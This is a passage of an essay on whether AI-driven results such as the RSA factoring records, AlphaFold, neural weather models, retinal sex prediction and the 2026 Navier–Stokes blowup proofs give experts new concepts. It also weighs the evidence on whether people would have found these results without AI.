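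The records used the general number field sieve, an algorithm from the early 1990s. To factor a number N, it looks for two different squares that leave the same remainder when divided by N. For N = 91, the squares 10² = 100 and 3² = 9 both leave a remainder of 9. So 91 divides 10² − 3² = (10 − 3)(10 + 3) = 7 × 13, which gives the factors. For a large N, the algorithm collects billions of relations between products of fairly small primes, a stage called sieving. It then uses linear algebra to combine some of these relations into a suitable pair of squares.

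Lu ran an open-source version of the algorithm, CADO-NFS, after moving its most demanding parts to graphics processors (GPUs). The technology site Root.cz describes the work in *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti*. The computation took about 4,900 GPU-days, including 3,813 for sieving. Cognition's AI agent, Devin, helped write and optimize the GPU code, tune the settings and organize the work.

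Lu estimated that the computation cost about $414,000 and said that sieving cost roughly a tenth as much as with the best publicly known methods. With those methods, the whole computation would have cost about $3.3 million. Lu stressed that the work was not a new mathematical attack on RSA.

Weis announced the second result in *RSA-896* (2026), a short note that lists the two factors and credits Claude. *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026) reports that Weis used Claude to adapt existing factoring software for GPUs, and that the computation took ten days and about 30 GPU-years. Weis used 2.2 times as much GPU time as Lu for a number 34 bits longer, while the standard formula for the algorithm's running time predicts about 2.6 times as much. The two may have used different GPUs, so the comparison is rough, but it gives no sign of a better algorithm.

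The monitoring site *Is RSA broken?* (2026) describes the year's factoring records as "faster engineering, not a math break". It estimates that RSA-2048, a commonly used size, is about 35 billion times harder to factor than RSA-896. In *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*, Ivezic (2026) also considers RSA-2048 out of reach of ordinary computers.

The records show AI doing expert work quickly and cheaply, but the central idea was about three decades old. Other engineers can reuse the GPU code and may learn programming techniques from it, but they won't learn a new way to factor numbers.

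A result from November may have gone further. *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that DeepMind's agents worked with cryptographers to cut the cost of forging signatures made with 1024-bit RSA keys, and found a cheaper way to factor such keys. If the savings came from changes to the attacks and not just from faster code, cryptographers may have a new method to learn. But the collaboration will make it harder to establish which ideas came from the AI.

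## Superhuman predictions that teach experts no concept

Some of the most accurate predictors in science, such as the neural network in Google's compiler, don't give users a rule they can apply elsewhere. In *On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence*, Krenn, Pollice and colleagues (2022) imagine an oracle that correctly predicts the outcome of every particle physics experiment and chemical reaction, and the function of every protein. They argue that scientists would use it but would still want to know how it reached its predictions.

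Krenn and colleagues use a definition of understanding from the philosophers Henk de Regt and Dennis Dieks. Scientists understand a phenomenon if they have a theory of it and can recognize the theory's characteristic consequences without exact calculations. By this standard, a computer that found the best battery material yet would add nothing to understanding unless chemists could use the underlying principle in other contexts.

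The standard is demanding, but computers have helped scientists meet it. In one example, calculations for ammonia under high pressure showed alternating layers of NH₂ and NH₄ where chemists expected a dense phase of NH₃. The researchers recognized a familiar acid-base reaction, in which some molecules take a proton from others. Chemists now apply this principle to matter under high pressure without running a simulation.

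### AlphaFold and the three folding problems

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular three-dimensional shape. Balasco, Esposito and Vitagliano (2025), in *Structural Biology in the AlphaFold Era*, repeat a classic estimate that a chain of only 100 amino acids has at least 3²⁰⁰ possible shapes. At 10¹⁵ shapes a second, trying them all would take about 10⁸⁰ seconds, and the universe is less than 10¹⁸ seconds old.

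Google DeepMind's AlphaFold learned to predict the final shape from known structures and from comparisons of related proteins. In CASP14, the 2020 round of a biennial prediction contest, AlphaFold 2's best predictions had a median error of 0.96 ångströms along the protein's backbone. The runner-up's error was 2.8 ångströms. (An ångström is a ten-billionth of a meter, about the size of an atom.)

Experimenters had determined about 200,000 protein structures in nearly sixty years, and the AlphaFold database now has predicted structures for about 200 million proteins. AlphaFold also estimates how reliable each prediction is, so biologists know which ones to trust. They use the structures to study harmful mutations and to interpret maps of which proteins interact.

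Balasco and colleagues distinguish three protein folding problems: predicting a protein's final structure, explaining which forces make that structure stable, and explaining how the protein reaches it so quickly. They conclude that AlphaFold has come close to solving only the first. *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction*, a 2021 commentary, dismissed as "semantics" the objection that a solution must include understanding, but agreed that the wider problem remained open.

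Balasco and colleagues tested AlphaFold on Gbeta1, a small, well-studied protein. Experiments had identified single mutations that can completely destabilize it, but AlphaFold still predicted nearly the normal shape with up to eight of them at once. It also predicts the normal shape for the separate chains of hemoglobin, although the real structure depends on the chains binding to one another and to an iron-containing group. Balasco and colleagues think this insensitivity to stability has helped AlphaFold, because it can predict a protein's working shape without accounting for what holds it together.

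There was still no physical theory of protein folding in July 2025, according to the review *When artificial intelligence meets protein research*. The nearest thing to a new principle comes from *FoldPAthreader* (2024), which used the AlphaFold database to study the order in which parts of a protein fold. It found that evolutionarily conserved parts tend to form first. A biologist can apply this rule to a new protein without a computer. But researchers found the rule themselves by analyzing structures AlphaFold had predicted, a use of AI that Krenn and colleagues would call a computational microscope.

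Brinkmann and colleagues cite AlphaFold as a machine discovery that is too hard to transmit to people, because it has not become human intuition as AlphaZero's play partly has. Their term "unlearnable" is too strong, because they infer it from the absence of new intuitions, not from any attempt to teach biologists what the network has learned.

### Neural weather models

Traditional weather forecasting programs use the equations of physics to calculate how the atmosphere will change from its current state. Neural models such as Google DeepMind's GraphCast learn from past weather data, without physical laws built in. *Auditing Learned Dynamics in Weather Models* (2026) reports that neural models match and sometimes beat the physics-based programs, and that forecasting centers are beginning to adopt them.

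*Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model* (2025) used a sparse autoencoder to find out what GraphCast had learned. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites the first network's activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary, in the hope that each feature represents one thing. The researchers found features for tropical cyclones and atmospheric rivers (long bands of moist air) by matching features with existing datasets of extreme weather. This part of the method could therefore only find phenomena that meteorologists had already catalogued.

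Some of the other features responded to positions on GraphCast's internal grid and often had nothing to do with the weather. *Auditing Learned Dynamics in Weather Models* notes that altering the cyclone feature changes developing hurricanes coherently, but warns that even a feature with a sensible label may improve a forecast without acting as the physical process the label names.

Meteorologists have thus learned something about the models, including that a network can form a recognizable representation of a cyclone from data alone. New knowledge about the atmosphere is still mostly a hope. In April 2026, *Mechanistic Interpretability Tool for AI Weather Models* said that researchers lacked a comprehensive understanding of what the models learn, and that such an understanding "might lead to new scientific discoveries". *Interpretability of AI weather models via intermediate decoding*, from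 October, still left open whether the models only interpolate between past situations or contain structure that could teach researchers about atmospheric processes.

### A patient's sex in a photograph of the eye

In 2018, Ryan Poplin and colleagues trained a network to tell a patient's sex from a photograph of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. Eye doctors could not do this and had no reason to try, since they know their patients' sex. The result surprised eye doctors enough that Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans* that nobody had yet replicated it. Later networks replicated the result.

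Researchers usually report the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), the probability that the network correctly ranks one male and one female eye. A score of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. People can take the same test by picking the male eye from a pair.

| Who or what judged | Training | Pairs judged correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Ophthalmologists, before a lesson | None for this task | 52% |
| Ophthalmologists, after a lesson | About 15 minutes | 66% |
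| The network used to prepare the lesson | 3,306 photographs | 66–73% |
| A formula combining known measurements | Photographs of young adults | 78% |
| A network built by clinicians without coding | 84,743 photographs | 93% |
| Poplin and colleagues' network | About 1.8 million photographs | 97% |

The photographs differed from study to study, so small differences between the rows mean little. The network in the fifth row, from *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning*, correctly identified sex in 87% of individual photographs from its own source but only 79% of those from another hospital.

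Researchers first looked for the cue by mapping the image regions that most influenced a network. Poplin and colleagues' maps highlighted the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye, and the blood vessels. The clinicians' network did much worse when disease affected the fovea, the center of sharp vision, which suggests it also used that region. Such maps show which regions influence a network but not which features it uses there.

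Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method* (2023), had their own network alter retinal photographs to look more male or more female. They noticed that the "male" versions gained thick, vessel-like tubes and a sharper optic disc. From such observations they drew 14 measurable hypotheses. Nine held up in 100 new photographs, and five of those held up again in another 400. According to those five hypotheses, male eyes have more vessel branches, more branching points, a greater total vessel length, more vessel coverage in the upper outer quarter of the retina, and a darker area around the optic disc.

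The researchers then taught these differences to 26 ophthalmologists and 31 people with no experience of retinal photographs. The lesson consisted of a short presentation and 50 practice pairs with feedback. On a test of 100 pairs without feedback, the ophthalmologists' experience gave them no advantage. Their scores rose from 51.6% to 65.9%, and the novices' scores rose from 52.0% to 66.2%.

This meets the definition of concept acquisition, since the doctors judged the test photographs without the network. The concept came partly from people, who turned the network's images into hypotheses. An earlier study had also found differences in vessels and around the disc by comparing measurements directly, though it too had started from Poplin and colleagues' result. Doctors have no use for the skill itself, but Delavari and colleagues hope to find signs of disease in the same way. A later paper,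 *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images*, looked for differences in how diabetes damages male and female eyes.

The study had no group that practiced with feedback but never saw the presentation, so it cannot show whether the stated cues or the practice helped. Practice alone can be enough. In *Deep learning can be used to train naïve, nonprofessional observers* (Hegdé, 2020), untrained people learned to detect patterns of cancer in mammograms from only images and feedback.

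### Why the doctors stopped at 66%

Experts are still not taught most of what the best networks can detect in a retina. One likely reason is that the signal consists of many weak cues. *Three-year changes in sex judgment using color fundus parameters* compares the retina to the human face, which also differs between the sexes in several ways.

A rough calculation shows how many cues a judge might need. A cue's effect size d is the difference between the male and female averages, divided by the spread within each sex. If the measurements follow bell curves, a judge who uses only that cue picks the right eye from a pair with probability

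Φ(d/√2),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The strongest of the five verified cues, the number of branching points, has d = 0.30, which gives 58%. Independent cues of equal strength combine into one with effect size d√k, where k is their number. Reaching 97% takes a combined effect size of about 2.66, and so about 80 independent cues as strong as the best one known.

By the same calculation, the five verified cues would give about 65% if they were independent. They overlap, because an eye with more branching points also tends to have more branches. The learners scored 66%, which suggests that they used almost everything the lesson offered or picked up something extra during practice. A doctor can keep five cues in mind but could not weigh 80 by eye. The network may use fewer, stronger cues that researchers have not found.

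People can also learn a skill that has no short description. Hegdé's volunteers improved through feedback alone, much as people learn to recognize a voice. An expert could acquire such a skill through enough practice, but they could not explain it to a colleague or extend it by reasoning.

In other cases a short rule exists but nobody has found it yet. Delavari and colleagues describe a study by Irving Biederman and Margaret Shiffrar of people who sort day-old chicks by sex, a job thought to take years to master. Once the researchers identified one simple distinguishing feature and explained it to novices, the novices quickly performed as well as professionals. Similarly, a single formula based on a knot's natural slope predicted the knot's signature as accurately as the whole neural network.

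### Reading concepts out of the networks

In 2022 Krenn and colleagues wrote that attempts to extract concepts from neural networks used in science had only rediscovered known ones. In one example, a network learned to predict the motion of planets and moons from 30 years of observations. A program then searched for short formulas that matched the network's behavior, and it recovered Newton's law of gravitation. The researchers had built several symmetries and physical laws into the method, which made the search easier. Extracting concept vectors from AlphaZero was an early attempt to find new concepts, and researchers have since applied related tools to protein and genome models.

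Lu, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026), in *Two Stages of Folding*, studied three protein-folding networks. Each keeps one record for every amino acid and another for every pair of amino acids, and updates both through a long series of blocks. The researchers copied a network's records for a protein with a hairpin, two strands joined by a tight turn, into the network while it was folding a protein with helices in the same place. They also did the reverse. Copying both kinds of record in every block produced the copied shape in about 40% of roughly 10,000 attempts across the two directions. Copying only the amino-acid records worked only in the early blocks, and copying only the pair records worked only in later ones.

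They then examined the records and found a direction in the activations that represented electric charge. When they pushed one helix toward positive charge and its neighbor toward negative, hairpins formed in all three networks. In the later blocks, the pair record contained the distances between amino acids, and changing them also produced hairpins.

These experiments show that the networks use charge and distance, and do not merely contain information about them. But structural biologists already know that opposite charges attract and help stabilize hairpins. In Been Kim's terms, the extracted knowledge lies in the overlap between what humans know and what machines know. The order of the blocks is not enough to support a new theory of folding, because the steps of a network's calculation need not match the steps a real protein goes through.

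Liu, Fan and colleagues (2026) worked on a larger scale in *Structure, Not Sequence*. They extracted 8,567 features from one of these networks, ESMFold, had a language model label them, and traced which features influenced others. Known biochemistry supported about 73% of the links. They rejected, for example, a link from a feature for the amino acids glycine and histidine to one for disulfide bonds, which only cysteine can form.

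A rejected link could be an error in the network, a wrong label or unknown chemistry. Agreement with known biochemistry is a sensible check on the method, but it cannot confirm a new concept, which would also fail the check. Only laboratory experiments on the rejected links could distinguish these cases.

The extracted concept with the best claim to novelty concerns Alzheimer's disease. Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers*, published in January 2026, examined Pleiades, a model from the company Prima Mente that can detect the disease from fragments of DNA in the blood. Nine features that tracked the length of the fragments accounted for most of the model's diagnoses, whereas earlier research had linked the disease to chemical marks on DNA.

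Goodfire then fitted a simple formula that used only fragment lengths, keeping 11 of 2,478 candidate measurements from 81 people. On 25 people from a separate study, the formula had an AUROC of 0.78, against about 0.55 for formulas based on the chemical marks or on the cells the DNA came from. The confidence interval for the 0.78 is 0.56 to 0.95, so the formula may be only slightly better than guessing. Goodfire also warns that fragment length could reflect how researchers collected the samples rather than the disease.

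If larger studies confirm the result, doctors will have a new diagnostic sign that they can state in a sentence. Cancer researchers already use fragment lengths, so the wider idea is not new. Genetic Engineering & Biotechnology News reports that Prima Mente is running longitudinal studies. Lu and colleagues also list a structural class of antibiotics among the insights people have gained from interpretation. Felix Wong and colleagues found that class in 2024 with explainable deep learning.

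### No concept, or one too large to hold

When experts can't extract a concept from a system, one explanation is that it has learned only statistical patterns. The title of a 2022 paper, *Current structure predictors are not learning the physics of protein folding*, expresses this view of AlphaFold's generation of models. The prediction for the mutated Gbeta1 protein supports it, since a system that understood what makes proteins stable should not predict a folded structure when eight mutations would have prevented folding. But AlphaFold trained on proteins that do fold, so its training didn't require it to learn much about stability. It could still have good concepts of protein shape.

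The opposite explanation is that the system has concepts that people cannot hold in mind. But Krenn and colleagues believe that a machine should always be able to transfer its understanding to a human expert, no matter how far ahead it is. They offer no proof, and chimpanzees cannot learn calculus, which is a reason for doubt. They propose that a machine has understood something if it can transfer that understanding to an expert, and suggest a test in which a referee questions both the machine and its pupil. This is only a sufficient condition, so a failed lesson would not show that the machine lacked understanding.

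Evidence from outside the training data can help decide between the two explanations. A network that only interpolates should fail when a familiar pattern breaks, as with destabilized proteins or weather more extreme than any on record. If a network succeeds there, and altering one of its internal features changes its answers consistently across many different cases, it probably has something like a concept.

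Researchers can then test how simply the concept can be stated by fitting formulas of increasing length to the network's answers and plotting their accuracy. If a short formula matches the network, as the natural slope did, the concept was teachable but nobody had extracted it. If accuracy keeps rising slowly as the formula grows to hundreds of terms, the network's advantage comes from weighing more evidence than a person can. For the retina, the known measurements reach 78% and the best network 97%, and nobody yet knows what accounts for the difference.

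## Evidence on whether experts would have got there without the AI

Researchers can often trace where an idea came from and test whether experts have learned it, but they cannot observe what would have happened without the AI. Every method of estimating how soon people would have found the idea on their own is therefore indirect and can mislead.

### Eighty years open, and how many people trying

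The easiest evidence to collect is a problem's age. Under a simple rule, a problem that has been open for T years has a probability of T/(T + t) of staying open for another t years. The unit distance conjecture was 80 years old when OpenAI's model disproved it, so the rule gives an 80/90 chance that it would have stayed open for another decade and about an 11% chance that people would have settled it in that time.

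The rule comes from J. Richard Gott, who reasoned that an observer is equally likely to come across something at any point in its lifetime. *Predicting future duration from present age* (Caves, 2008) shows that this reasoning does not justify a prediction once the observer knows the thing's age, because the answer then depends on how long things of that kind usually last. In 1996 the rule gave the Chicago White Sox, who had last won baseball's World Series in 1917, a 10% chance of winning by 2005, the year they next won. If every team had been equally likely to win each year, their chance would have been 26%.

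*On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures* (Hisano and Sornette, 2012) gives a rough time scale for settling conjectures. It covers 144 conjectures from a Wikipedia list, of which mathematicians had settled 60. The data fitted a constant chance of about 1% a year that an open conjecture would be settled, or an average wait of 100 years. At that rate, any open conjecture has about a 10% chance of being settled in the next decade, whatever its age. Gott's rule gives nearly the same chance for an 80-year-old problem, but 33% for a 20-year-old one.

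Even this estimate is easy to misuse. Hisano and Sornette gave a 41% chance that someone would settle P versus NP by 2024, which is roughly what a rate of 1% a year gives for the 53 years after 1971, when the problem was posed. But by 2012, 41 of those years had passed without a solution, and the same rate gives only 11% for the remaining twelve. Their list of conjectures also probably omits many that people settled within a few decades, since a problem usually has to stay unsolved for a while to become famous.

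Hisano and Sornette worried mainly that the number of mathematicians keeps growing. They assumed it grows about 2% a year, in line with world population. If work on a problem grew at that rate, the past 80 years contained as much work as 40 years at today's level, and the next ten will contain as much as 11. Applying Gott's rule to work instead of years gives 11/(40 + 11), or about a 22% chance of a solution in the next ten years, twice the 11% it gives for years.

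The rule misleads far more when few people were trying. The problems in this table could all be 80 years old:

| Work so far | Work in the next ten years | Chance of a solution by the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 800 person-years | 10 person-years, because most people have given up | 1% |
| 800 person-years | 100 person-years, the same pace as before | 11% |
| 2 person-years | 2 person-years | 50% |
| 2 person-years | 20 person-years, because the problem has become fashionable | 91% |

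The unit distance conjecture may belong near the bottom of the table, because most of the effort probably went into proving it and very little into looking for a counterexample. A problem's age is good evidence only if there is also a record of serious attempts in the right direction, but mathematicians seldom publish failed attempts.

### Published ingredients and double discoveries

If every ingredient of an idea was already in print, experts could in principle have combined them, but this is only weak evidence that they would have done so without the AI. Most proofs combine published ingredients, and finding the combination is the hard part. A field with 1,000 known techniques has about 41 billion possible sets of four. The evidence is much stronger if someone had already combined most of the ingredients and was still working on the missing step.

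When two groups independently find the same thing at about the same time, the idea was probably close to being discovered anyway. A rival group that would need ten more years on average has about a 0.8% chance of finishing within a month of the first group. If it would need only one more year on average, the chance is about 8%, or about ten times as high.

When two groups make the same discovery, this suggests that experts would have made it without the AI, but only if the groups worked independently. Groups that hear the same rumor or use the same language model are not independent. The lack of a second discovery is weak evidence that experts would not have made it without the AI, because people usually abandon a problem once someone else has solved it.

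### Forecasts, comparison groups and hints

Experts who make a forecast before a discovery cannot be biased by having seen the answer. But a mathematician who recently forecast a solution within five years may have expected an AI to find it, so the forecast does not show what people would have done without AI.

A comparison group without AI gives the most direct evidence. In the network game, one of 600 people in the human-only populations found the better strategy, so the researchers could estimate how rare the discovery was without AI. Research mathematics has no such group. Some mathematicians avoid AI, but because they chose to, they may differ from their colleagues in other ways.

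Researchers could also give experts hints and count how many they need. Timothy Gowers only imagined doing this for the unit distance proof. Hints can be measured in bits. A hint that picks out one of 1,024 equally promising approaches carries 10 bits, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024. Gowers's first hint was to look for a counterexample. An expert who was 99% sure that the conjecture was true would gain log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits, from learning that it was false, which helps explain why Gowers considered this hint so valuable.

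An AI company could run this experiment before publishing a proof, with experts who have not seen it. Inviting them would still reveal that a solution exists. No company appears to have tried it.

### What people had done on Navier–Stokes

The 2026 work on the Navier–Stokes equations comes closest to a natural experiment. Two mathematicians who did not use AI, two who used it heavily, and a system of thousands of AI agents all worked on the same line of research.

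The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to fluids. In 1934 Jean Leray proved that they have solutions in a generalized sense, but nobody knew whether a smooth flow always stays smooth or can "blow up", reaching infinite speed in a finite time. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for an answer. Its official problem has four versions, A to D. Proving A or B would show that flows stay smooth, while proving C or D would show that a flow can blow up. C and D allow a smooth outside force to act on the fluid.

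| Date | Who | Result | Use of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021–2024 | Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa | Blowup for simpler fluid equations, at first with rough forces | Apparently none |
| August 2026 | Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge | Blowup for the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity, with a smooth force | Heavy |
| September 5, 2026 | OpenAI | Blowup for Navier–Stokes with a smooth force | About 10,000 agents |
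| November 20, 2026 | Buckmaster and Alpöge | Blowup for Navier–Stokes without a force | Heavy |

In Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, Córdoba recalls that ten years ago nobody believed Navier–Stokes had a singularity. Opinion began to change after Thomas Hou and Guo Luo found a blowup for the Euler equations inside a cylinder in 2013. *Finite Time Blowup for an Averaged Three-Dimensional Navier-Stokes Equation* (Tao, 2014) then showed that a modified version of Navier–Stokes with the same energy law can blow up. Most researchers followed Hou and Luo in using computers to search for a flow that blows up.

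Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa took a different route, which Martínez-Zoroa began in his 2021 doctoral dissertation. Tao (2026), in *Finite time blowup with smooth forcing term for the incompressible porous medium*, explains that the strategy adds ripples to a flow in stages, with the ripples at each stage much finer than those before. The larger motion amplifies each new ripple at the right time, so the flow becomes more violent while the outside force needed to keep the equations balanced stays small.

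The difficulty is keeping the force smooth. For a ripple of size a and frequency k, the mth derivative is about a·kᵐ. Suppose the nth ripple in the force has frequency 10ⁿ and size 10⁻²ⁿ. The ripples shrink as n increases, but their third derivatives grow like 10ⁿ, so the total force is not smooth. The force is smooth only if the ripples shrink faster than any negative power of their frequency, as ripples of size 10 to the power −n² do.

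By 2023 the pair had found a blowup for the Euler equations with a rough force. In 2024 they found one with a smooth source for a simpler equation, which describes fluid in a porous material. Buckmaster and Alpöge spent about a year extending this work with Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex. Progress was slow until August 2026, when they obtained a blowup for Euler with a smooth force. They also believed they had one for a version of Navier–Stokes with weakened viscosity but, according to *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), withheld it because they had not finished verifying it.

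### Ten thousand agents for 88 hours

According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the company's researchers heard a rumor on September 1 that people had solved two Millennium problems. They set groups of agents to work on all the open ones. The agents were copies of a new internal model and could run code and exchange messages. On Navier–Stokes, some groups worked on statements A and B and others on C and D. As an easier exercise, nearly 100 agents worked on the Euler equations without a force and found a blowup in about 50 hours.

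OpenAI then moved agents from the other problems to Navier–Stokes, gave them the Euler solution and used Codex to share the best insights between groups. About 88 hours after the first launch, a group of roughly 10,000 agents had a proof of C and D. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write and check the Lean version.

The agents wrote about 130 billion tokens, or word fragments, on Navier–Stokes alone. At about three words for every four tokens, a person reading 250 words a minute would need more than 3,000 working years to finish. *After Math* (De Toffoli and Duede, 2026) quotes Buckmaster calling the current period in mathematics a "Deep Blue–Kasparov moment". The comparison partly fits because Deep Blue also won largely through its computing capacity.

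### The dispute over credit

Buckmaster announced his and Alpöge's results late on September 7, a few hours before OpenAI's announcement. Live Science's *'Why would you ruin your career?'* reports him saying that almost nobody else was trying to use a smooth force, so he saw its use in OpenAI's proof as a "bright red flag". He had put drafts of the work into Codex, and he says OpenAI did not answer when he asked whether it had trained the model on them. He said he was not accusing anyone, and he has called for an independent investigation.

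OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before it was public. At first it also wrote that it could not rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize* quotes a stronger denial from a day later, in which the company called it "impossible" that Buckmaster's Codex prompts from the previous two months had influenced the system, including through training. Those two months include the August breakthrough but not the earlier part of the collaboration.

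Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reported that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof followed a method similar to the pair's, although Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI said its agents had solved the Euler problem by completely different means. The similarity does not show that OpenAI used the drafts, since Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's papers were public, the agents could read a stored copy of the internet, and OpenAI had assigned some agents the versions of the problem that allow a force. But nobody outside the company can easily trace where the ideas came from. *Navier–Stokes, AI and the future of research in mathematics* (2026) points out that the manuscript lists only OpenAI as its author, which hides what the staff, the agents and earlier work each contributed.

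The newsletter *No. 025* (Torres, 2026) reports a similar complaint from the mathematicians Andreas Thom and Gabor Kun, who believe that an OpenAI proof from August drew on their ChatGPT conversations about a conjecture of Mikhail Gromov. Whether or not they are right, researchers will find it hard to call a discovery independent if one side used the other's software.

The dispute matters more for who gets credit than for whether experts could have reached the result without AI. If the drafts influenced OpenAI's model, its proof built on work that two people had done with AI. If they did not, two AI-assisted efforts separately extended the same published strategy within about a month. Either way, two mathematicians had developed that strategy without AI.

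### The proof without a force

In September OpenAI solved the Clay problem as written, but Scientific American reported that many experts imagine the problem without a force. It was unclear whether anyone could remove the force, because the method depended on it.

On November 20, Buckmaster and Alpöge released a proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations can become singular without an external force. Tao (2026) writes in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that the proof follows "one of the expected paths". Buckmaster and Alpöge used a computer to build a flow that approximately repeats itself at ever smaller scales, then proved that an exact solution exists close to it. Under the Navier–Stokes equations, a pattern half the size can move twice as fast and finish its cycle in a quarter of the time. If the first cycle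 takes one second, all the cycles together take 1 + 1/4 + 1/16 + … = 4/3 seconds, so the speed becomes infinite within that time.

Buckmaster and Alpöge relied heavily on AI here too, so their proof does not show what people could have done alone. But it followed the route most specialists already favored, and others were making progress on that route with much less help from AI. In early September, Ganeshram, Duruisseaux and Anandkumar published a candidate for a blowup in the Euler equations without a force, found with a neural network trained to satisfy the equations. Tao (2026) called their work completely independent of Buckmaster and Alpöge's and "relatively AI-light", with AI otherwise doing mainly secondary tasks such as the literature review. Ganeshram, Duruisseaux and Anandkumar had not yet proved that their candidate leads to an exact solution.

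### How near was a human solution?

Gott's rule gives very different chances of a solution within ten years depending on the starting date. Counted from Leray's work in 1934, the problem was 92 years old, which gives a 10% chance. Counted from Martínez-Zoroa's 2021 dissertation, the approach that OpenAI's agents extended was five years old, which gives 67%. The second starting date fits the successful method better. Only a handful of people were using that method, so its potential was still largely unexplored.

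Experts' forecasts also changed quickly. In June 2026, Howlett (2026) reported in *The million-dollar race to ‘blow up’ math’s hardest equations* that experts had once called the problem centuries beyond their grasp, but that some prominent mathematicians now thought a solution was close. Anyone who relied on the older forecast would have concluded in September that OpenAI's agents had done something far out of human reach. On September 3, Tao (2026) described a solution generated mainly by AI as "increasingly realistic". Four days later he wrote that a blowup, even one without a force, looked "very feasible" in the near future. By then Buckmaster had made his talks with OpenAI public, so Tao may have known of the company's result when he made this last forecast.

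The rumor on September 1 was wrong, since nobody had yet solved the full Navier–Stokes problem, but even so it worked as a hint, because it persuaded OpenAI that the Millennium problems were worth millions of dollars of computing. A rumor could have persuaded human experts in the same way. Once the answer was public, others followed. *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part II* (2026), a November paper on a forced blowup, acknowledges AI only for help to "prepare and polish" the article. The paper cites OpenAI's manuscript, so its authors had far more than a hint.

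The experiment has no control group of experts who kept working without AI or news of the solution. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa come closest. By August 2026, three years after their result for the Euler equations with a rough force, they had not reached one with a smooth force. Martínez-Zoroa told Quanta Magazine that it "would have been nice to do this ourselves". Their record suggests that AI saved years, but two people are too few to estimate how many.

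### Not yet reached, or not reachable

The Navier–Stokes case shows that people had not yet reached the result. An idea may be unreached simply because nobody had the time, and an AI that works faster or in more copies will then get there first. Only an idea that people could not have reached shows Bostrom's third kind of superiority, qualitatively better thinking.

AI has reached many results before people. If the problems that OpenAI settled in October were like the famous conjectures that Hisano and Sornette studied, people would have solved about four of the 372 in the following year, and half of them within about 70 years. The comparison is rough, since many of the 372 were probably less famous and fewer people may have been working on them. Even a 70-year lead would not show that people could never have solved the problems without AI.

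No documented case clearly meets the stricter standard. Experts who studied the unit distance proof thought people could have found it without AI, and Aaronson thought people could have resolved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture with some more years of work. The Jacobian counterexample is a better candidate, because a brute-force search would almost certainly have missed it. But within weeks of seeing it, mathematicians found simple ways to construct it, and a person could have discovered it in one of those ways.

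The autumn's least understood proofs might still pass the test. Dana Moshkovitz found the code in the Unique Games proof alien, though she suspects a more natural one exists. After an initial look, Tao thinks the proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis draws on the full power of modern number theory, which would make its ingredients human, but nobody has yet extracted its strategy. Proofs like these are the most likely to contain ideas that people could not have found, but they cannot pass the test until experts learn those ideas, which has not happened yet.

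If people can learn an idea, no evidence could prove that they could never have reached it without the AI, since with unlimited time they could have written the same argument. Gott's rule, too, can only suggest when people would succeed, because the chance of a solution approaches 100% as the years ahead increase. Evidence can still raise the estimate of how much human work the idea would have taken.

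A fair contest could raise that estimate and also rule out speed and numbers as explanations. Researchers would give one copy of a model an unsolved problem and about as much working time as one expert gets. Several experts would work on the same problem for years with the same literature and increasingly strong hints. If the copy succeeded alone, and the experts still failed after most of the hints but could then learn the idea and use it elsewhere, better thinking would be the most plausible explanation. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes effort is nearly the opposite of this design. The unit distance proof is closer, because the model produced it in one attempt, though nobody gave experts the same problem and a series of hints beforehand.

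### The disappearing comparison group

Such a contest will become harder to run, because few experts still work without AI. Córdoba used to joke that he did not need AI because he had Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who now says, "I'll have to adapt, clearly."

It is hard to separate the human contribution once AI is part of the work. Buckmaster and Alpöge's collaboration also produced *Extending the Córdoba-Martínez-Zoroa IPM Blow-Up to Uniformly Space-Time Smooth Forcing* (2026), which gives an unusually clear account of who did what. Claude first reproduced the earlier proof, then generated an overly complicated version of the new one, which the mathematicians simplified with many of their own ideas. Claude and Codex wrote most of the text and kept track of the constants. Even this account cannot show whether the mathematicians would have had those ideas without seeing Claude's version.

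Researchers may also publish less about what they are close to finding. Live Science quotes Tao's warning that a rumor alone can now set off a massive AI effort on a problem, which gives people a reason to keep promising directions to themselves. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's published papers are the main evidence of how near people were to finding a Navier–Stokes blowup. If others stop publishing such partial results, later AI discoveries will look further beyond human reach than they were.

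An AI company could withhold a random half of its new proofs for five years and count how many of those problems other people solve. But those people would use AI too, and rival companies would probably solve many of the problems first. So the count would measure how soon the world would have found the ideas without that company's model, rather than how soon people would have found them without AI.
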